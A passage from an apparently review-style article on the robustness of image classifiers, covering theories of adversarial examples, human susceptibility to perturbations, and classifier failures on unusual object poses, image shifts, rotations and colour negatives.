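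The theorem also covers every way of dividing pictures into classes, including the way people do it. If its assumptions held for photographs with a small U, human labels would be just as fragile. Ilyas and colleagues similarly object that adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, so near-total vulnerability on those datasets must be avoidable.

Later theorems rest on assumptions about the network instead of the pictures. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work. Training selects unusual weights, so a proof about random or typical weights doesn't establish what happens in a trained network.

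In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) attributed the problem to the angle of the classifier's boundary. Photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the training pictures perfectly but be tilted so that it lies close to them in a direction in which they barely vary. A small step in that direction then crosses the boundary. They thought overfitting caused the tilt, which fits Nakkiran's black and white pictures but not the 43.7% result in the wrong-label experiment, since quirks learned through overfitting wouldn't help with new photographs.

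Salvatore and colleagues measured the region of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network's confidence in, say, "cat" passed 0.9, and repeated this to collect a sample. They then estimated how many dimensions the sample filled with the participation ratio:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the sample varies in only one direction and 3,072 if it varies equally in all of them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The sampled "cats" looked like noise. CLIP's regions were similarly vast, and the region for a string of random letters was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

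If each class's region fills almost the whole space of possible pictures, every picture is near every class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions were farther from random starting points. Even in the most robust network, the regions had about 250 dimensions.

High dimension is correlated with a close boundary but may not be the reason for it, because the two measurements are not independent. Each search starts from noise that varies in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change is enough to make the network confident, the sample keeps nearly all the dimensions of the noise, so a high dimension may just be another sign that the boundary is close.

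### Too little data

Networks might be robust if they were trained on enough pictures. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple mathematical model with two classes of random points. According to Ilyas and colleagues' summary, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier in this model, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. That square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture of the usual size, though the number of examples needed also depends on constants in the model.

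A classifier based on one noisy example has slightly wrong weights for every pixel. On ordinary pictures these errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose changes that make them add up. Averaging over more examples reduces these errors.

Salvatore and colleagues see the success of adversarial training with extra, computer-generated pictures as practical support for the theory that robustness requires more data. But even if robustness requires a minimum amount of data, ordinary training with that much data may not achieve it. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a similar model in which the most accurate classifier depends on fragile features even when the true distribution is known exactly, so unlimited data wouldn't help without a different training goal. They think the two theories are compatible, since a network that doesn't use fragile features has less information to learn from in each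 picture and so needs more pictures.

### Superposition: more features than neurons

A more recent theory concerns features inside the network, which researchers often describe as directions in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can store many more features if they overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works well when few features are active at once, because the interference between them stays small.

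An attacker can make the interference large. Suppose a "dog" feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. Activating one of these by 0.1 adds 0.01 to "dog", but activating all 100 by the same amount adds 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear theory, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels. Perturbations may look like noise to people because they combine many unrelated features.

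Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that as superposition formed in a very small network, the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled. They were reluctant to say how much this matters in real networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using a toy network that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased both superposition and vulnerability, with a correlation of about 0.99 between the two under one type of attack. The researchers then tested the reverse direction by training the networks on adversarial examples, and superposition fell. The match was imperfect, since vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were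 often more resistant than expected from their amount of superposition.

Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study ResNet18. This second network tries to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features chosen from a large dictionary, and it should do worse when there is more superposition. It did better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that they have less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary network, projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the weaker fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

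These results fit the theory but don't isolate superposition as the cause. Adversarial training may remove fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts, which would leave fewer features to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on its robustness. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects superposition to robustness, but a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than that from toy models.

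If superposition is the main cause, a more robust network can represent fewer features, because fewer of them can overlap. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Are people immune?

In many of these theories, human vision serves as proof that a classifier can do better. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested that assumption on 38 people. They built perturbations to fool ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Pixel values could change by up to 32/255 of their range, which is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough to notice. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and had to choose between two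 labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

Any visible disturbance might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so some pictures had the same perturbation turned upside down for comparison. Most people were less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target more than half the time in all three groups, so the perturbation did more than blur the picture and influenced what they saw.

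The bias was significant only when people answered quickly, and with no time limit the perturbations generally didn't change the label a person gave.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people's judgements also respond to subtler changes that a viewer might dismiss as a flaw in the image. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that small perturbations generated using ordinary networks barely affected people, but perturbations of a similar size from adversarially trained networks often changed the category people reported.

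It is less clear whether people and networks see the same thing in such pictures. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict which label a machine will give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak, varied between people and pictures, and fell close to chance after controls for the choice of pictures and answer options. Some participants seemed to be guessing from colour and other superficial cues. However, these studies asked people to match a machine's label, which doesn't test whether a perturbation changes their own.

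Human vision is not immune, but it is far more stable than an undefended network, whose accuracy can fall to zero under a perturbation of 4/255. The comparison is unequal, however, because an attacker can compute gradients through a network but not through a brain, so every perturbation tested on people was a transfer attack. Elsayed and colleagues note that people with unlimited time might still be highly vulnerable to perturbations that attackers cannot find using current networks.

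## What happens when a familiar object is seen from an unusual angle?

Human judgment is also the standard for failures on unaltered pictures of familiar objects in odd poses. An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Three numbers give the position (left or right, up or down, near or far) and three give the rotation. Yaw turns a car as a turntable would, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tilts it onto its side.

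### Searching through poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) controlled all six numbers by using 3D computer models instead of photographs. They bought about 100 models and kept the best 30: 20 vehicles and 10 other things that might appear in a street, such as a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. They used a renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene as a flat picture, to show each object against a plain grey background. They mainly tested Inception-v3, the network that the 3D-printed turtle had fooled.

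The program drew three million pictures of each object, with a million random poses under each of three lighting levels. Every rotation angle was equally likely, and the object's centre could be anywhere in the frame and at any distance within a wide range. Inception-v3's median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%. The paper's best-known claim, that such networks misclassify 97% of an object's pose space, comes from this figure.

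Lighting made little difference to this outcome. For a typical object, accuracy varied by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst lighting. That is large relative to an accuracy of 3.09%, but accuracy stayed very low at every lighting level.

The wrong labels varied widely. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and a typical object received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7. Most errors were less confident than that. The typical confidence was 0.21 for a wrong label and 0.41 for a right one.

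### Random search and gradient search

Random sampling measures how often a classifier fails. A targeted attack instead searches for a pose that produces one chosen label:

maximise f_t(R(w))

where w is the list of pose numbers, R(w) is the rendered picture and f_t is the confidence in the target label t. The object's shape and surface stay the same, unlike in the turtle experiment.

Ordinary renderers don't compute gradients, so Alcorn and colleagues estimated them by finite differences, using two renders per number. A black-box attacker can do much the same with pixel values. If the loss is 2.300 just below the current value and 2.298 at 0.001 higher, the slope is −0.002/0.001 = −2, and the search raises the number to reduce the loss. They stored each angle as a cosine and a sine because 0 and 360 degrees are the same rotation. This gave nine numbers in total, so each of the 100 steps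 took 18 renders. They also tried a differentiable renderer, which computes approximate gradients directly.

| Search method | Target label reached | Typical confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradients from finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from the differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The differentiable renderer's gradients were noisy, and its result isn't strictly comparable with the others because its set-up differed slightly. Random search did well partly because it had only six numbers to search over, whereas earlier attacks involved thousands of pixel values. It also helped that the targets were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had already produced most often for each object.

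### How small a turn is enough?

To measure sensitivity, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses of each object, all of which Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They replaced one of the six numbers describing each pose with 100 random values in turn and kept the other five fixed.

| What changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Typical smallest change that caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
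| Up–down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% in apparent size |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The last column gives medians, so many starting poses failed after an even smaller change. Testing a hundred random values can also miss the smallest change that causes an error. But the starting poses were random, and many may have been unusual views that the classifier barely recognised. The table therefore doesn't show that turning an upright, centred bus by 8 degrees usually changes its label. In later experiments, networks were highly accurate within 10 degrees of the upright pose.

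### What the 97% includes

The figure depends heavily on which poses are counted. In the differentiable renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues set up to match the main one closely, the object's centre was between 2 and 30 units from the camera. Their tests of ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8 units. If the main experiment covered the 2-to-30 range evenly, the object was closer than 4 units in about 7% of its pictures and farther than 8 in 79%. If an object just filled the frame at 8 units, only about a sixteenth of its area would be visible at 2 units, and it would cover about 7% of the picture at 30. Extreme close-ups are therefore a smaller part of the problem than distant views, and Inception-v3's correct answers were concentrated among the nearer poses.

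An experiment with balls suggests that distance and cropping can't explain all the errors. A ball looks similar from all sides, so its rotation hardly matters, but it can still be too close, too far away or partly outside the frame. In the same random search, the error rates were 4%, 4% and 5% for three soccer balls, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. Some of the wrong labels for the last two were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. However, the pattern on a soccer ball may be unusually easy to recognise at any size.

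The 97% is also a median, and accuracy varied widely between objects. Inception-v3 was right on 0.29% of the jeep's poses and 49.88% of the umbrella's. The mean error rate across the 30 objects was 92.9%. Several of the lowest scores were for vehicles that resemble other ImageNet classes, such as the minivan, minibus and police van. People might also confuse some of these vehicles from below or far away, but the experiment didn't measure how many of the random poses people could name.

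Rendering itself seems to be a minor cause of the errors. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.23% of renders in which the objects were upright and turned only in yaw, compared with 77.45% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The figure for renders is somewhat inflated because Alcorn and colleagues kept only 3D models that the network recognised well. In 56 pairs of a photograph and a render of the same object in the same pose, the network gave both images the same top label 71.43% of the time.

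They also collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and rendered their own models in the same poses. The network mislabelled 98.3% of the renders based on photographs with unusual views. It correctly labelled about 45% of those based on photographs that looked like typical ImageNet pictures. Videos of a real phone, street sign, umbrella and pair of jeans also contained odd views that it mislabelled with high confidence. Poses that fool the classifier clearly exist outside the renderer, but the 97% figure isn't an estimate of how often it fails on photographs.

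### Do other networks fail on the same poses?

Alcorn and colleagues chose 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested other networks on them. The median error rate across objects was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's matched the wrong label Inception-v3 had given.

The AlexNet figure is less striking than it looks. AlexNet failed on 99.67% of all random poses of these objects, not only those that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, so nearly any set of poses would have seemed to "transfer" to it.

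YOLOv3, an object detector that draws boxes around objects as well as naming them, tended to fail on the same poses as Inception-v3, even though it was trained on a different dataset. The test used 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misread, but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence. Its accuracy on the misread poses varied greatly by object, at 0.3% for the school bus and 67% for the umbrella.

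### Photographs of objects in odd poses

Photographs avoid the doubts about rendering, but most show objects in their usual positions. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph household objects in randomly chosen poses. Each worker's phone showed an animated box turning into the required orientation, with its faces labelled to match parts of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The worker held or propped up the object to match. The instructions covered 50 orientations, three camera angles and four kinds of room, and workers could match an orientation to within about 20 degrees. After checks, 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs remained, in 313 classes.

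On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's. The newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap stayed large. Most of the objects in ObjectNet's pictures were near the centre and in full view, which should have made the task easier.

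Pose isn't the only cause of the drop in performance, because people were also told to put objects in rooms where they don't belong. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), a reanalysis, points out that many of the pictures also contain several objects. Applying the classifiers to the object alone recovered around 10% to 15% of the lost performance, but Borji still concluded that the networks do far worse on this dataset.

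The gap is now much smaller for some models. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that one standard version of CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model, scores 64.4% on ImageNet and 54.7% on ObjectNet, a gap of under 10 points. The comparison with 2019 isn't exact, because ObjectNet tests of CLIP often have it choose among only the 113 shared classes, which is easier than choosing among 1,000. *Perception Encoder* (2025) also tests its models on the full set of classes to avoid the bias of a reduced list.

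A model can improve on ordinary photographs while getting worse on ObjectNet. When the same CLIP model was trained further on captioned web pictures, its ImageNet accuracy rose to between 65.3% and 66.6%, depending on the training method, but its ObjectNet accuracy fell to between 51.0% and 51.6%. Newer encoders can improve on both. *SigLIP 2* (2025) introduces a family of encoders that scored higher on both ImageNet and ObjectNet than the other openly available models in its comparison.

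### Which networks cope best with rotation?

ObjectNet changes several things at once, so it can't show how much rotation alone reduces accuracy. To separate the effects, Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used 3D models again. They rendered 17 objects, including an airliner, a tank and a rocking chair, against two natural backgrounds and a grey one. They turned each object about one axis at a time and kept its size fixed. They included an object only if a ResNet-50 correctly labelled more than 90% of its views within 10 degrees of upright, so all 17 were easy to recognise when upright.

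Away from the upright pose, all 38 networks did worse, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. Convolutional networks and transformers suffered similarly, and so did networks with different training objectives. The amount of training data made more difference:

- **Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2**, which learned from 300 million pictures, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points.
- **The SWAG networks**, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, also did well but didn't beat it.
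- **Networks trained only on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet pictures** did poorly as a group.
- **CLIP** was an exception. It had learned from 400 million captioned pictures but did less well than that would suggest. Unlike the leaders, it had no further training on the ImageNet classes.

The size of the network also mattered. The L2 version of EfficientNet has 480 million adjustable weights. A smaller version with 66 million, trained by the same method on the same 300 million pictures, did no better than many networks trained on far less data.

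Even the best network made mistakes that people would probably avoid. It mistook a tank at 90 degrees for a shield, a cannon for a harp or a guillotine, and a bicycle for a unicycle. Other errors were more understandable, such as naming the wrong kind of shark when a hammerhead's head wasn't visible. Abbas and Deny looked at the pictures to judge which errors people would avoid, but they didn't test people.

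All the networks performed worst when an object was turned 90 degrees out of the plane of the picture, so that the camera saw a different side of it. Rotating the object within the plane was only slightly less harmful for most networks. The strongest networks did better without the natural background, while weaker networks benefited from an upright scene behind the object.

The networks did worse when changes were combined. Turning the object about all three axes lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points, and changing its size as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. With both changes, the best network was right on 75% of the pictures. Multiplying the accuracy under rotation by the accuracy under resizing predicted most of these results. For example, a network that is right on 80% of rotated pictures and 70% of resized ones should be right on about 56% of pictures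 that are both rotated and resized. This helps to explain the 97%, since that experiment varied all six pose numbers together.

Real objects again caused smaller drops in accuracy. Abbas and Deny tested about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks, including two versions of CLIP, showed almost no drop. However, people who walk around an object rarely film it from below or turn it over.

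### ViewFool: searching for the worst view

These averages are a poor guide to the worst view a camera might reach. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched for such views with a method that can start from photographs of a real object. It first trains a neural radiance field, or NeRF, on about 100 pictures taken from known positions. This small network learns what colour and density to assign to each point in space, and can then draw the object from new positions.

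The search adjusts six numbers that rotate and shift the camera. A single bad view would be fragile, because nobody can place a real camera exactly and the NeRF's pictures differ slightly from reality. ViewFool therefore looks for a whole range of bad views:

maximise (average loss over views drawn from p) + λ · H(p)

Here p is a probability distribution over camera positions, and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of how spread out p is. The weight λ sets how much entropy counts in the search. With λ at zero, the distribution can shrink to a single point.

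ViewFool draws 50 views from a distribution of camera angles and positions, renders them, and measures the classifier's loss on each. It then shifts the distribution towards the views with the highest loss, and repeats the whole process 100 times. The method needs only the classifier's outputs. It avoids computing exact gradients through the renderer, which would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one 400-by-400-pixel picture. Limits on the camera angles and position keep the object recognisable to people.

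Dong and colleagues tested it on 100 detailed 3D models. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 correctly labelled about 80% of ordinary views of these objects.

| Views | ResNet-50 errors | ViT-B/16 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random views within the limits | 53.98% | 47.52% |
| Views drawn from ViewFool's distribution | 88.79% | 82.14% |
| ViewFool's best view, as the NeRF draws it | 98% | 92% |
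| The same best view of the original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

Random views caused errors about half the time, so the search raised an error rate that was already high. The spread term increased the error rates in the last row. Without it, errors on the original models were 87% and 77%, although views drawn from the distribution fooled the networks slightly more often. Rotation contributed most to the errors. When the camera could only shift, the best view fooled ResNet-50 on 46% of the original models and ViT-B/16 on 32%.

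Dong and colleagues also assembled ImageNet-V, a test set of views found by searching for failures. The accuracy of 40 classifiers fell sharply on it, but because of how the views were chosen, the scores don't describe ordinary use. ViewFool can miss some weaknesses because its distribution of viewpoints has one centre, and an object may be hard to recognise both from above and from behind. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises it for not finding diverse views. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues replaced the single centre with several and used the new search to build a larger test set, ImageNet-V+.

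### How do people compare?

Unlike the experiments above, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and classifiers on the same pictures. The researchers used 3D models from 51 ImageNet classes, shown without a background. They rendered 180 random rotations of each object and had Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 label them. For each object, they kept one upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet labelled correctly and, if there was one, a rotated view that it got wrong. This gave 147 pictures, 96 of them rotated.

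Twenty-four people, five vision networks and seven multimodal models each chose between two labels for a picture, so guessing would score 50%. The wrong label came from the predictions of EfficientNet, which wasn't included in the comparison.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
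| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People had unlimited time but took two seconds on average, and they did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones. The vision networks scored over 30 percentage points lower on rotated objects. Their score of 67.1% is closer to the 50% expected from guessing between two options than to people's performance.

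Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise to interrupt further processing. At 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to roughly the level of the networks. At 150 milliseconds, the loss was much smaller, and people recognised upright objects easily. People evidently need more time to recognise an object in an unusual pose than in a usual one.

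Choosing poses that had fooled EfficientNet could have biased the test against other networks. The five vision networks did score only 54.2% on those poses, compared with 80.0% on poses EfficientNet had labelled correctly. But people scored close to 100% on the second group too, while the best vision network reached only 82%, so the bias doesn't explain the whole gap between people and networks.

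Similar scores at 40 milliseconds don't mean that people and networks see in the same way. Ollikka and colleagues checked whether they failed on the same pictures, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pictures. If they actually agree on 79%, then κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. The vision networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while people used its overall shape. People who saw a jellyfish only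 briefly sometimes chose "lampshade". The networks avoided this mistake, probably by using the fine pattern on the jellyfish's body.

### Where has the gap closed?

Among the multimodal models in this test, the two Gemini models did about as well as people. Gemini 1.5 Flash and people differed by about one picture out of at most 96 rotated pictures. GPT-4o and SigLIP did clearly better than the vision networks but much worse than people, and the two Claude models did no better than the vision networks.

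Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why Gemini did well. Its training data may have included more rotated objects, or even these 3D models, which were available online. Multimodal models, like people, also read both options before answering, so they could reinterpret the image. On the poses EfficientNet had misclassified, rewording the question lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

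These models are now several generations old, and recent tests of their successors mostly measure related skills instead of the ability to name a familiar object in an odd pose. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports scores on 24 visual tasks, including jigsaws, paper folding and questions about three-dimensional views. The leading models still differ widely in their average scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged 92.6% on the standard test set and 80.6% on a set built to differ from it. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were near 30% on the standard set and below 15% on the other. These averages combine all the tasks, so they don't show how well each model handled the three-dimensional ones.

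A change of camera angle affects the strongest models less than small ones. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests how well models judge from a picture how far a task has progressed, given a demonstration filmed from the same angle or a different one. On one measure, GPT-5 scored 89.4 in both cases, while a model with three billion weights, trained for the task, fell from 84.0 to 67.8. But GPT-5's average error on another measure rose from 14.6 to 20.5 when the angle changed.

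People are still better than models at checking whether several views of a scene are consistent. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tested this by editing one object in a scene so that its appearance was impossible given the other views, then asking models and people to find it. Most of the models were much more accurate on distant objects than on near ones, in some cases by more than 15 points, while people were about equally accurate on both.

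*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well image encoders match the parts of an object across views. CLIP and the DINO family held up best overall as the views became more extreme, while SigLIP 2 got substantially worse, despite its strong results on ObjectNet. DINOv3 was usually the best, but it was among the worst on extreme views of coat racks and guitar stands.

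## What happens when the picture is turned upside down, shifted or colour-inverted?

Classifiers often have trouble with photographs that have been turned, shifted or recoloured, even though these changes add nothing new to the picture, unlike turning the object itself in three dimensions, which can bring a new side of it into view.

The word "inverted" can mean upside down or colour-negative. An upside-down image is rotated by 180 degrees, with its colours unchanged. A colour-negative image stays the right way up, but dark and light change places, so black becomes white and red becomes cyan. A vertical flip, which mirrors the picture from top to bottom, differs from both. It is equivalent to turning the picture upside down and then swapping left and right, so any writing in it comes out mirrored.

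### Small turns and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much damage a slight tilt and shift can do. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. That is 3 pixels in each direction for MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, and 24 for ImageNet. If θ is the angle and (a, b) the shift, a pixel at position (u, v) from the centre moves to

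u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

Rotating an image by 30 degrees and then shifting it 3 pixels along the first axis moves a pixel at (10, 0) to about (11.7, 5). The new positions rarely line up with the pixel grid, so the program blends neighbouring pixels. It fills the empty corners with black.

| How the turn and shift were chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
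| No change | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst on a grid of 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The accuracy for one random choice is an average over the allowed range, and suggests how a classifier would do on carelessly framed pictures. The grid result is a worst case, where a picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all 775 combinations. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy was 61% and the worst-case accuracy was under 3%. Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did, with a worst case of 24.7% for rotations alone and 66.2% for shifts alone.

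Turning a picture moves part of it out of the frame, but this doesn't explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep everything in view and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Gradient search did surprisingly badly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where 200 steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random choice of angle and shift. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks where the search could get stuck, unlike the nearly equal peaks that PGD reaches in attacks on pixel values. A classifier could also misread a picture at one angle, read it correctly at a slightly larger one and misread it again at a larger one still. But an attacker doesn't need gradients to search over only three numbers, the angle and the two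 shifts. Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles make 775 combinations, few enough to try them all using only the network's outputs.

Training networks to resist small pixel changes did little to protect them against these turns and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks had a worst-case accuracy of 6.0%. The equivalent MNIST network scored 1.2%, below the ordinary MNIST network's 26.0%.

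### Moving the whole picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested an even smaller change, a shift of the entire picture by one pixel. This is unrelated to the one-pixel attack. They applied the same kind of shift to 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, without searching for a harmful one, and counted how often the top label changed.

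In one test, the researchers cut a random square from each photograph, as is common in training, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224-by-224-pixel background and moved it by one pixel. Where the table gives two figures, they are for copies of the network from two software packages.

| Network | Label changes, ordinary crop | Label changes, shrunken picture on black |
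|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5% and 6% | 11% and 18% |
| ResNet50 | 14% and 6% | 29% and 20% |
| DenseNet121 | 7% | 19% |

The often-quoted figure of 30% applies to small pictures on a black background, which are unlike the training data. These rates also include changes from a wrong label to the right one, so they measure instability rather than lost accuracy. Even so, the label changes between two versions of a picture that people can't tell apart.

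With ordinary crops, how often the label changed also depended on how typical the picture was. Azulay and Weiss measured typicality by each picture's similarity to the ten most similar training pictures. The label almost never changed for the most typical pictures, such as a centred close-up of a dog's face, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical.

### How downsampling makes position matter

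A convolutional filter's response moves with the pattern it detects, so without downsampling, the responses should add up to the same total wherever the pattern is. But most networks downsample to save computation, with some layers keeping only every second response in each direction. The total can therefore change when the pattern moves.

Suppose a filter responds with 1 where it finds an ear and 0 elsewhere, along a row of seven positions. The next layer downsamples the row by keeping only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The ear's response survives if the ear is at position 3 but disappears if the ear moves to position 4. Blurring the row first can prevent this. The example below, adapted from one by Azulay and Weiss, blurs by spreading each response over five positions with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

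| Step | Ear at position 4 | Total | Ear at position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Downsampled without blurring | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Blurred, then downsampled | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Values below 5 then set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Blurring makes the totals match again, but the last step is non-linear and makes them differ. Networks contain many such steps, so blurring only partly solves the problem. In networks with added blur, a one-pixel shift still changed the label of about 15% of the shrunken pictures.

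Repeated downsampling makes the problem worse. Azulay and Weiss put the combined downsampling factor for one network, InceptionResNetV2, at 60. The network's output is certain to stay the same only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one in every 3,600 possible shifts.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the outputs of a network's early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate was higher for deeper layers. They also trained a small CIFAR-10 network without downsampling. Shifts never changed its label, and its accuracy, around 80%, was about the same as that of a similar network with downsampling. This design needs too much computation to be practical for large pictures.

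### Colour negatives

A program makes a colour negative by replacing each colour value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x. Edges and shapes stay in place, but nearly every pixel changes, often by far more than the usual limit for an adversarial attack. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained convolutional networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. Their data included photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign.

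| Pictures | Classifier | Originals | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | 99.2% | 34.7% |
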